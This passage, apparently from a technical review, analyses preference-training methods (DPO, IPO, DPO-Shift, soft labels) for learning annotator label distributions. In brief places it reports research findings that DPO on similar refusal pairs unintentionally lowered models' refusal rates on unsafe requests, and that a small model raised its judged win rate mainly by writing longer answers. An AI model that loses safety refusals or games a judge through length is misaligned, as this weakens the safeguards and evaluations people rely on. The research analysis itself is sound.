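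They do recognise that a larger λ makes training more stable near the end, and they used 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the last. Exact optimisation would have multiplied the error by −9 in the first round, and by 0.8 at 5.0. Their benchmark scores nevertheless rose in ever smaller steps, with no sign of such swings, probably because real training stops long before the optimum. They made two passes over the data in each round, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that later fell to 1 × 10⁻⁷.

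### Why stopping early helps

As the model moves from 50/50 to 98/2, it passes through 60/40, and a short run may happen to stop near there. Kruzhilov stresses that beta also scales the gradient. A low beta therefore both moves the optimum further from the starting point and slows training towards it.

Suppose that each label has its own adjustable score and that every step uses all the pairs. With beta at 0.1, reaching 90/10 takes about seven times as many steps as reaching 60/40. But nothing in the loss indicates when to stop, and the gradient still has about 90% of its initial strength as the model passes 60/40.

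A single stopping point also can't suit every item. Suppose the annotators split 60/40 on a second post too, but the model starts at 90/10 on it. When the first post reaches 60/40, the second has only fallen to about 73/27. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that early stopping can reduce the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves the model towards the wrong target.

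A more reliable remedy is to draw new rejected answers from the current model at every step. Once the model reaches 60/40, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, so the push towards "toxic" stops and only a weak pull back to the reference model remains. The two balance at a ratio of $1.5^{1/(1+\beta)}$, so with beta at 0.1 training settles at 59/41 instead of 98/2. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' result that DPO with constantly refreshed rejected answers is almost the same as SFT. The standard recipe overshoots because its rejected answers come from the model as it was before training, so they keep pushing it towards "toxic" after it has reached 60/40. The drawback of fresh samples is that the model must generate text throughout training, which DPO was meant to avoid.

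### When the rejected answer is always the model's favourite

Taking the model's most likely answer as the rejected one can make DPO overturn a majority that the model had right.

Suppose annotators label a text "toxic" 60% of the time and "harmless" 40% of the time, the model matches this split exactly, and its most likely answer, "toxic", is the rejected answer in every pair. In 60% of the pairs the annotator also chose "toxic", so the two answers are identical and the pair has no effect on training. The other 40% all train the model to prefer "harmless", and no pairs train it to prefer "toxic". The loss therefore keeps falling as the probability of "toxic" approaches 0, whatever the value of beta.

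In the idealised setting with one score per label and beta at 0.1, the model loses its correct majority in about ten steps, whereas moving from 50/50 to 60/40 takes more than forty. If a second round follows, the model now gives "harmless" the highest probability, and "toxic" is the preferred label in every useful pair.

If a model correctly predicts the majority label, the cases where it differs from the annotator are those in which the annotator was in the minority. Training only on these cases, as if they were the model's mistakes, therefore means training only on minority labels. This happens even when each item has only one label. For example, annotators might label 60 of a hundred similar posts "toxic" and 40 "harmless". If the model answers "toxic" to all of them, the 60 agreements are dropped and it trains only on the 40 "harmless" labels.

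Sampling at a low temperature causes a milder form of the same effect. At a temperature of 0.7, a model whose true split is 60/40 produces rejected answers at about 64/36. DPO then moves the model to 56/44 with beta at 1, and to 21/79 with beta at 0.1. The rejected answers should therefore be sampled at a temperature of 1, with no filter that removes unlikely answers.

### What a majority vote throws away

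Many datasets keep only the winning label. "Toxic" is then the chosen answer in every pair for the 60/40 post, and the optimum is 100% "toxic" for any beta. A 51/49 split becomes indistinguishable from a 99/1 split. Even setting beta to 1 cannot restore the shares, because the target has changed.

A label from one random annotator contains less information about an item than a majority vote, but it can be better for learning the distribution. If 60% of annotators would label each of many similar posts "toxic", about 60% of the single labels are "toxic", so a network that treats the posts alike can learn the right shares. A majority vote of five annotators comes out "toxic" on 68% of such posts, and a vote of 25 on 85%. Using more annotators but keeping only their majority vote therefore moves the target further from the human distribution.

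Single labels are also a problem because a network with enough capacity can memorise the label for each post. Keeping every annotator's label avoids both problems, as does training on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label instead of only the most common one.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

With few labels per item, the data can show far more agreement than there is among people. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, three people picked at random will all prefer it 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base their main criticism of DPO on this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

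The Bradley-Terry formula gives a preference of exactly 100% only if the difference in reward is infinite. When the data always favour one answer, the DPO optimum therefore gives the losing answer a probability of 0, and the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect, however large beta is. Written comments are especially prone to this problem because a particular human comment usually appears only once in the data, and always as the chosen answer.

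Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to a hidden choice in the objective. They write preference training in a general form:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *y* comes from the model and *y′* from the source of the comparison data, $p(y\succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′*, and τ has the same role as beta. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which has no upper limit. An increase in preference from 99% to 99.9% raises Ψ as much as one from 50% to 91%.

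RLHF has the same optimum in theory, but they argue that the problem is less severe in practice. Its separate reward model never reaches the infinite rewards that would best fit the data, partly because engineers deliberately limit it, so the penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection.

Their alternative is Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which sets $\Psi(q)=q$, so that the reward for an answer can never exceed 1. It uses the same pairs as DPO. Write *g* for the change in the log-ratio between the chosen and the rejected answer:

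$$g=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(g-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap *g* between the two answers widens. IPO sets a target for *g*, and its loss rises again once the model goes past it. If the reference model gives each of two possible answers 50% and the first always wins, DPO ends at 100% for the first answer, whatever the value of beta. IPO ends at 62% with τ at 1 and at 99% with τ at 0.1, so τ controls how far the model moves.

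Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on problems with three or four possible answers and no prompt. They consider these tests sufficient to prove that IPO learns better than DPO from sampled preferences. The tests illustrate the algebra, but they involve no language model or human data.

IPO's objective doesn't target the human distribution either. For the post with annotators at 60/40 and the model at 50/50, the average loss is lowest at $g=0.1/\tau$, where *g* is now the change in the log-odds of "toxic". This gives 52/48 with τ at 1 and 73/27 with τ at 0.1. The second result is much better than DPO's 98/2 at the same parameter value, but only a τ of about 0.25 gives 60/40, and the right value varies between items. With τ at 0.25, a post on which people split 90/10 would end at 83/17. IPO also fails if the pairs always reject the model's favourite label. At the same τ,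 training on such pairs would move a model that correctly starts at 60/40 to 17/83.

Another limitation is that IPO's target is a fixed distance from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the IPO loss can be 0 while the rejected answer is still the more likely one. Suppose the reference model gives the human's label a probability of 0.1 and the rejected label 0.8. With τ at 0.5, the loss is 0 when the rejected label is still almost three times as likely as the human's. Yang and colleagues point out that every method derived from the RLHF objective, including IPO, stays tied to its reference model in some way.

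### Annotators with different standards

A 60/40 split over whether a post is toxic can arise in several ways. Perhaps 60% of annotators apply a strict standard and always call such posts toxic, while the rest never do. Or perhaps every annotator is unsure and would say "toxic" six times out of ten. If the training data don't record who gave which label, the two cases produce the same preference pairs and the same trained model.

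Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information of this kind, which affects people's judgements but isn't among the model's inputs. They study data in which people compare two answers, as when annotators choose the better of two chatbot replies. Their main theorem is that, if all pairs of answers are equally common, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such data ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means an answer's average win rate against the others.

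For example, suppose 51% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. Reply A is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But B beats C every time, so its average win rate is 74.5%, compared with 51% for A. The fitted reward ranks B first. If the reference model has no preference and beta is 0.1, DPO gives B about 99.9% of the probability. This is a poor description of what these people would choose, since B is the favourite of only 49%, although someone could defend B as a good compromise.

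The theorem also casts doubt on one of the toy tests of IPO, in which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO favoured the first of four answers and IPO the fourth. The fourth answer won 75% of its comparisons and the first only about 50%, so exact DPO should also have favoured the fourth, unless some pairs were more common than others. For a real network, the mix of pairs can matter even more, as in the one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues.

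Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot asks users whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather hear about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although the information matters greatly to the minority. The researchers prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone. They also prove that comparisons give the correct ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences behave like the same random noise for every answer.

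Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the model which was which. The replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected that the combined data mixed two standards. In annotation, it could flag the items on which people apply different rules. The method doesn't make a language model give each answer as often as people do, because it changes the reward model and not the objective that uses the reward.

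### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues consider a perfect reward model. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. With no penalty for departing from the reference model, the best policy is to give the first answer every time, because its reward is slightly higher. The usual penalty prevents this but introduces the reference model's bias. With two answers and beta at 1, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the share of people who prefer it.

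If the reference model gives the first answer a probability of 99% and 60% of people prefer the second, the optimal model still gives the first answer 98.5%. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme form "preference collapse", in which the model practically ignores one side of human opinion. In the annotation recipe, the reference model cancels out when beta is 1, but not when people compare answers directly or when the rejected answer is simply the opposite label.

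Long answers make collapse more likely because probability differences at each token multiply, often making one of two sampled replies far more probable than the other. When Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, the first reply's share of the pair's combined probability under the reference model was mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. A one-word label is less prone to this problem than a written comment.

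One variant of RLHF replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, so that training maximises the average of $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y \mid x)$. The solution is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which gives each answer exactly its share under the Bradley-Terry formula. The first version failed badly on free text. OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ended with a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) Rewarding variety encourages nonsense because almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. A second version therefore rewards variety only among answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps the old penalty for the rest.

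Xiao, Li and colleagues report that, with beta at 1, the second version brought Llama-2-7B 29% closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did. With beta at 0.1, the best setting in their results gave an improvement of only 13%. With beta at 1, the average reply also grew from 108 to about 250 tokens, and in the best run entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards variety. The comparison is with a reward model's preferences, not directly with people's.

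They leave a DPO version to future work, but the algebra suggests one. The KL penalty consists of two parts, a reward for variety and a pull towards the reference model, and nothing requires them to have the same weight. Giving the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of γ changes the DPO loss for one pair to

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}-\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

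When γ is 0, the reference model drops out of the objective and the optimum matches the human shares. If there are only two labels and the opposite label is always rejected, this objective is the loss from Feng and Yang's paraphrase task, which equals the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss when beta is 1. So for a yes-or-no label, correcting DPO's objective to target the human distribution turns it back into SFT.

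## What goes wrong during training, and does small size make it worse?

A common problem in real preference training runs is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely even though its lead over the rejected answer grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

### How the chosen answer loses probability

The DPO loss allows the chosen answer to become less likely but doesn't require it. If each label had its own adjustable score, as in the update worked by hand for the forum post, training on a single pair could never cause displacement, because only the chosen label's score would rise.

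A language model computes every token's score from the same list of numbers, the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far. Each token also has its own list, the unembedding, and its score is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of their matching entries). When DPO changes the hidden embedding to move two tokens' scores apart, it changes the score of every other token too.

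In a made-up example with one number per list, the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The model gives "No" a probability of 0.85, "Never" 0.05 and "Yes" 0.10, and DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". The score for "No" minus the score for "Never" equals the hidden number, so the only way to widen the gap is to increase that number. An increase of 1 adds 1 to the score for "Yes", takes 1 from "No" and takes 2 from "Never". After rescaling, "No" has fallen to 0.53 and "Never" to 0.01, while "Yes" has risen to 0.46. The loss has gone down as intended, because the ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown from 17 to 46.

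Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They used prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement, ran one pass of SFT on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen answer's probability | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
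| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Mainly "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

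Displacement also occurred without the SFT pass, and with IPO in place of DPO. It occurred in the largest model too. On "Yes over No", displacement was greater in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one.

Whether this harms annotation depends on how the software reads the answer. A move from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless if the software ignores capitals. With two permitted labels and rescaled probabilities, displacement doesn't show in the result, because only the ratio between the labels counts. Rating scales are more at risk, since neighbouring ratings are similar in the way that "No" and "Never" are. If the unembeddings of the ratings 1 to 5 lay in order along a line, correcting a 5 to a 4 would raise the score for 1 the most. Real unembeddings are less tidy, but this risk is a good reason to check the whole distribution after training, not only the two answers in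 the training pair.

### Longer answers

For written comments, length alone can cause displacement. Suppose a teacher's comment has 8 tokens and the model's has 40, and training makes every token in both 5% less likely. The teacher's comment is now 34% less likely and the model's 87% less likely, so the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's has grown about fivefold. This lowers the loss, even though the only change is that both comments have become less likely.

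Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Write $h^+_k$ for the hidden embedding just before token *k* of the chosen answer, and $h^-_k$ for the same in the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\;\sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

When models were trained on sets of 512 preference pairs with different CHES scores, the probability of the chosen answers fell further on sets with higher scores and rose on those with the lowest. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict this displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, because nearly all the inner products in the score are positive and a longer rejected answer adds more of them. Pairs with a brief human comment as the chosen answer and a wordy model comment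 as the rejected one are therefore likely to be among the worst.

In their most worrying test, Razin and colleagues tried to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per request from the model itself and preferred refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs were very similar. DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised it, but by less. Filtering worked when it kept up to about 15% of the pairs, so an annotation project with 2,000 human comments would lose most of its data and keep only 100 to 300 comments.

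### Rejected answers that were already unlikely

A different problem arises when the rejected answer is one the model would hardly ever write. The preferred and rejected written answers soon diverge, so DPO lowers the probability of a word in the rejected answer without raising the probability of an alternative at the same point. A gradient step that lowers one word's probability raises the scores of all other words, each in proportion to its current probability.

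Pushing down an unlikely word concentrates probability on the word that is already most likely. Suppose that after "This argument is" the model gives "unclear" 0.6, "weak" 0.3 and "bonkers" 0.1. One step of size 1 against "bonkers" changes these to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, so "weak" loses probability even though it was in no preference pair. A step against "unclear" instead gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, which spreads the probability out. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the concentration the squeezing effect. It can also lower the probability of the chosen answer when that answer is not the model's most likely one, and human comments contain many words that a model would not have ranked first.

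*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the problem to the rejected responses, where updates grow fastest along the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes a training method that penalises this curvature.

The squeezing account implies that rejected answers are best sampled fresh from the current model. The model usually assigns these a high probability, so pushing them down does less damage. For projects that must use someone else's rejected answers, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes including them in the SFT data, so that they are less unlikely when DPO begins. The chosen and other answers then lose probability more slowly. This fix is awkward for annotation because it first trains the model to write comments that people did not write.

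The refusal pairs were fresh samples from the model itself, but they still caused severe displacement because the two answers in each pair were too alike. A good set of pairs needs rejected answers that the model might plausibly give but that differ in substance from the human answer.

### DPO-Shift

A simpler remedy is to weaken the push against the rejected answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number *f* between 0 and 1:

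$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-f\,\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

They first measured the problem in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, using pairs of model-written answers that GPT-4 had ranked. After ordinary DPO, both the chosen and the rejected answers had become less likely on average, in test pairs as well as training pairs. Perplexity on the chosen test answers was 19.0 with DPO and 4.5 with the small change of setting *f* to 0.95.

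Lowering *f* below 1 usually shrinks the margin between the two answers. For a single training step, Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the gain in the chosen answer's log-probability and the change in the margin are both proportional to 1 − *f*. The chosen answer gains only if its gradient points broadly the same way as the rejected answer's, as it did in 71% of test pairs. Lowering *f* reduced the margin in 82% of pairs. Values just below 1 kept most of the margin, while 0.5 shrank it much more. When *f* was raised to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

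Better perplexity did not reliably mean better answers. On MT-Bench, where a judge model gives replies to 80 two-turn questions a score out of 10, DPO-Shift beat DPO in 7 of 16 settings for Llama and 3 of 16 for Qwen. The setting with the excellent perplexity scored slightly below DPO on Llama and tied with it on Qwen. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the probability of rejected answers may help DPO generalise better than SFT to unfamiliar data.

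Perplexity on human answers is closer to the goal of annotation than a chatbot score is, so the trade looks more attractive here. In ordinary DPO, a pair has no training effect when the model's sample is identical to the human label, because the two rewards cancel. In DPO-Shift with *f* below 1, they no longer cancel, and the pair becomes a weak SFT example.

### Learning the style instead of the judgement

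Differences in style alone can make the DPO loss collapse, as happened with the teachers' essay comments. Suppose a teacher's comment is short and blunt, and the model's is polite and 40 tokens long. If training makes each of those 40 tokens 63% less likely, the log-ratio changes by about 40, and with beta at 0.1 the scaled margin reaches 4. The weight on further updates from that pair then drops from 0.5 to 0.018. Any difference in substance between the comments may depend on one or two words, and the model has almost stopped learning from them.

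*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, links such pairs to squeezing. It finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", because that answer's gradient stays large and noisy even after the loss has become small. Pairs that differ mainly in style can therefore harm training as well as waste data.

A low loss can also come from memorising the pairs. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 128 pairs of chatbot replies, which they split by how clearly the model ranked the chosen reply above the rejected one before training. A separate reward model's ranking matched the human choice on 83% of the clear pairs but only 59% of the unclear ones. DPO's loss fell almost equally fast on both groups and was similarly low after 30 steps. If the model had been learning a general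 idea of what people prefer, one would expect the loss to fall faster on the clear pairs.

PORT gives less weight to tokens where the rejected text looks unusually likely compared with the chosen text. With 30% of the training labels deliberately flipped, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 56.8% to 67.6%. That is impressive for repairing errors, but annotation projects should be wary of it. When people disagree, the unclear pairs include minority judgements, and a method that relies on the model's initial estimates would tend to give those judgements less weight.

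Matching the style of the two answers is the most direct control. SFT on human comments already does part of this, because samples from the fine-tuned model should have roughly the right length and tone. One can also draw several samples and keep the one closest in length to the human comment, or have a model rewrite the rejected answer, as Franzone and colleagues did for legal answers. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. A quick test is whether a simple classifier, given only length, punctuation and common phrases, can pick out the human comment. If it can, DPO can use the same features to tell the two answers apart.

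Matching the comments in a pair also carries a risk, because more similar pairs cause more displacement. The two comments should match in style but disagree about the argument. For example, a blunt eight-word comment that praises the argument could be paired with a blunt eight-word comment that faults it.

### Does DPO work less well in smaller models?

The usual evidence that small size makes problems in DPO training worse comes from *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025). DPO raised the MT-Bench score of Mistral-7B by 0.34, but it raised that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model by only 0.07 and lowered that of a 500-million-parameter model by 0.02. Gao, Wan and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of small models.

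The full results make the pattern much less clear. The table shows MT-Bench scores for four student models trained on the same preference pairs. ADPA and ADPA+ are the paper's own methods.

| Student model | Before | DPO | ADPA | ADPA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.12 | 4.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.53 | 5.08 |

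Llama-2-7B gained 0.03 from DPO, less than the 1-billion-parameter model's 0.11 and less than a tenth of what Mistral, a model of about the same size, gained. On a second dataset Llama-2-7B gained 0.25, so the choice of preference pairs matters too. The learning rates may also have differed, since Gao and colleagues give 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the Mistral run and a maximum of 10⁻⁵ for their experiments in general. Only the smallest model had the same result on both datasets, a drop of 0.02.

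#### Help from a larger teacher

Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA) gives the small model a more detailed signal than one comparison per pair. Gao and colleagues first train a larger teacher with DPO and keep a copy from before that training. The student then generates an answer, and at every position the method compares the probabilities that the two versions of the teacher give each next token. If DPO raised the teacher's probability for "unclear" from 0.2 to 0.3, that token has an advantage proportional to log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41. Training shifts the student towards tokens with a high advantage, while an SFT term keeps it close to the preferred answers in the data. ADPA+ adds an earlier stage in which the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on both the preferred and the rejected answers.

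ADPA+ raised the 500-million-parameter model's score by 0.21 and the 1.8-billion-parameter model's by 0.60, so lack of capacity can't be the whole reason DPO did so little for them. But the smallest model gained the least from ADPA+ too, and almost nothing from ADPA without the copying stage, so its size probably does limit it somewhat.

The source of the text the teachers comment on made a large difference. When Gao and colleagues used the preferred answers instead of the student's own, the 1.8-billion-parameter model won only 30.6% of comparisons with the standard version. When they used the rejected answers from the dataset, the model won 49.1%, nearly a tie. This supports training on text with the kinds of flaws a small model produces, although the text need not come from the model itself.

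Using ADPA for annotation would require a teacher trained on the same annotators' labels, or the student would learn someone else's preferences. Even with such a teacher, ADPA could cause sharpening, because the advantage term is highest when the student puts all its probability on the best token, and only the SFT term counteracts this.

#### Changing the margin

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, kept the pairs and changed the loss. Their best variant, APO-hinge-zero, treats the two answers separately:

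$$\big[1-\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big]_+ +\big[1+\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with 0, so each half is meant to switch off once its answer has moved far enough. The test used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a judge compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

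| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruct model | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| APO, the method it modifies | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| Margin-sigmoid, their other main variant | 31.1% | 13.9% |

The abstract's claim that such changes "significantly enhance" small models is too strong. The new loss beat the older one by 2.0 points, but each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

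The proposed explanation doesn't fit either. Yao and colleagues credit the gain to the loss switching off, which would make the model concentrate on hard pairs. But they also report that, with beta at 0.1, most pairs never reached the point where this happens. To reach it, the chosen answer would have to become about 22,000 times as likely, which is impossible for a label that starts at a probability of 0.3. Until then, the loss pushes the two answers apart at a constant rate, which doesn't protect against displacement.

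The row for ordinary DPO shows a small example of a shortcut. The model's win rate rose while its length-controlled win rate fell, which suggests that it gained mostly by writing more. Yao and colleagues suspect that small models are especially prone to this, but they tested only one size.

### Can a small model label its own pairs?

When human labels are scarce, one option is to let the model itself decide which of two answers people would prefer. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, tested this on three datasets, where guessing scores 50%.

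| Dataset | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Nectar | 49.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 63.4% | 71.2% |

The two smallest models performed at chance on every dataset, and better prompts didn't help the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Larger models did well on Nectar and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences, but even the 14-billion-parameter model was at chance on HH-RLHF, where people supplied them. People agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, so no judge could score very high on it.

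The small models did contain some of the missing information. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs. The probe reached 57.7% on HH-RLHF and 75.3% on Nectar using the 0.6-billion-parameter model's activations. The failure is therefore at least partly in turning what the network represents into an answer. The standard annotation recipe avoids self-labelling because its chosen answers come from people, but projects that have a small model pick its own best or worst sample would face this problem.

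### Size, data, LoRA and compression

The same study gives the clearest evidence on data quantity. Galatolo and Beloucif used the probe to label 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then compared DPO on those labels with DPO on smaller sets of the original human labels. The probe's labels gave better results than 1,000 human labels for four of the five models. With 2,500 human labels, the human labels gave better results for all five models, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

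Small size seemed to make training less stable. The 0.6-billion-parameter model sometimes produced broken output with both kinds of label. However, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma also produced broken output with IPO, and the paper reports no such trouble with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models may memorise wrong labels more readily. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their 7-billion-parameter model did so more than their 4-billion-parameter one, though it was also an older model from a different family.

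There is reasonable evidence that DPO works less well below about a billion parameters. Between 1 and 8 billion, model family, dataset and settings affect the results at least as much as size does, and displacement was no milder in the largest models that Razin and colleagues tested.

Galatolo and Beloucif used LoRA in every run, so they can't separate its effect from that of model size. Feng and Yang compared LoRA with full training on GPT-2 and found that DPO added more after LoRA, because SFT had achieved less. A large gain from DPO in a small model may therefore only mean that SFT with LoRA left more room for improvement.

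There is even less evidence about the effects of quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The poor results of Loftus and colleagues on predicting agreement could be partly due to the 4-bit compression, the choice of pairs or the models themselves. Distinguishing these causes would require a run at full precision.

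## Can preference training reflect how far annotators agree?

An ordinary preference pair records which answer was preferred, but not how clearly. Several methods add a number to each pair to indicate how clear the preference is.

### Soft labels

The most direct method is to attach a soft label, the share of annotators behind the chosen answer. Write $\hat p$ for that share and *m* for the scaled margin, the same quantity that DPO puts inside the sigmoid. The loss for one pair becomes

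$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-\hat p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\hat p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second is the DPO loss for the same pair with the two answers swapped. Researchers call this loss conservative DPO. Its slope with respect to *m* is $\sigma(m)-\hat p$, so it is lowest when the modelled preference, $\sigma(m)$, equals the annotators' share, $\hat p$. If training goes past that point, the next update moves $\sigma(m)$ back towards $\hat p$. Ordinary DPO is the case $\hat p=1$, which has no such minimum because the loss keeps falling as *m* grows.

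If two of three annotators choose "toxic" and the third chooses "harmless", the modelled preference should be 2/3, which requires a margin of log 2, or 0.693. The margin is beta times the change in the log-odds of the two labels, so with beta at 0.1 the log-odds must change by 6.93. If the reference model gives both labels the same probability, the odds of "toxic" end up at 1,024 ($2^{10}$) to 1, compared with the annotators' 2 to 1. Soft labels therefore give training a finite target, but at ordinary values of beta they don't remove sharpening.

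For a yes-or-no label, the soft label that would produce the right odds is $\sigma(\beta(h-r))$, where *h* is the annotators' log-odds and *r* is the reference model's. In the example this is 0.517, well below 0.667. If the reference model already gives odds of 2 to 1, the correct soft label is 0.5, and a soft label of 2/3 would take the model to 2,048 to 1. But a project that knows the shares well enough to make this correction could also train on them directly, without any pairs.

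Keeping one preference pair per annotator has the same effect as using soft labels, because the average DPO loss over the three pairs in the example equals the soft-label loss.

Small groups of annotators are also a problem. If three people happen to agree, the soft label is 1, and the loss again has no stopping point. The standard statistical remedy of adding one imaginary vote to each side would turn three out of three into four out of five. At a beta of 0.1, though, a soft label of 4/5 still means odds of about a million to one. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) gives much less extreme results with soft labels. With an even reference model and its own parameter, τ, at 0.1, it would end at 84% "toxic" for the item with two votes out of three.

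### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested the soft-label loss on text generation, found it disappointing and proposed an alternative. It replaces the probability of the chosen answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, $\pi(y_w)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_l)^{1-\hat p}$, and does the reverse for the rejected answer. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves the DPO loss with a smaller margin:

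$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

A pair with a unanimous vote keeps its full margin, one with a two-to-one vote keeps a third of it, and one with an evenly split vote has no effect on training. At the start of training, each pair's effect on the model shrinks in the same proportion.

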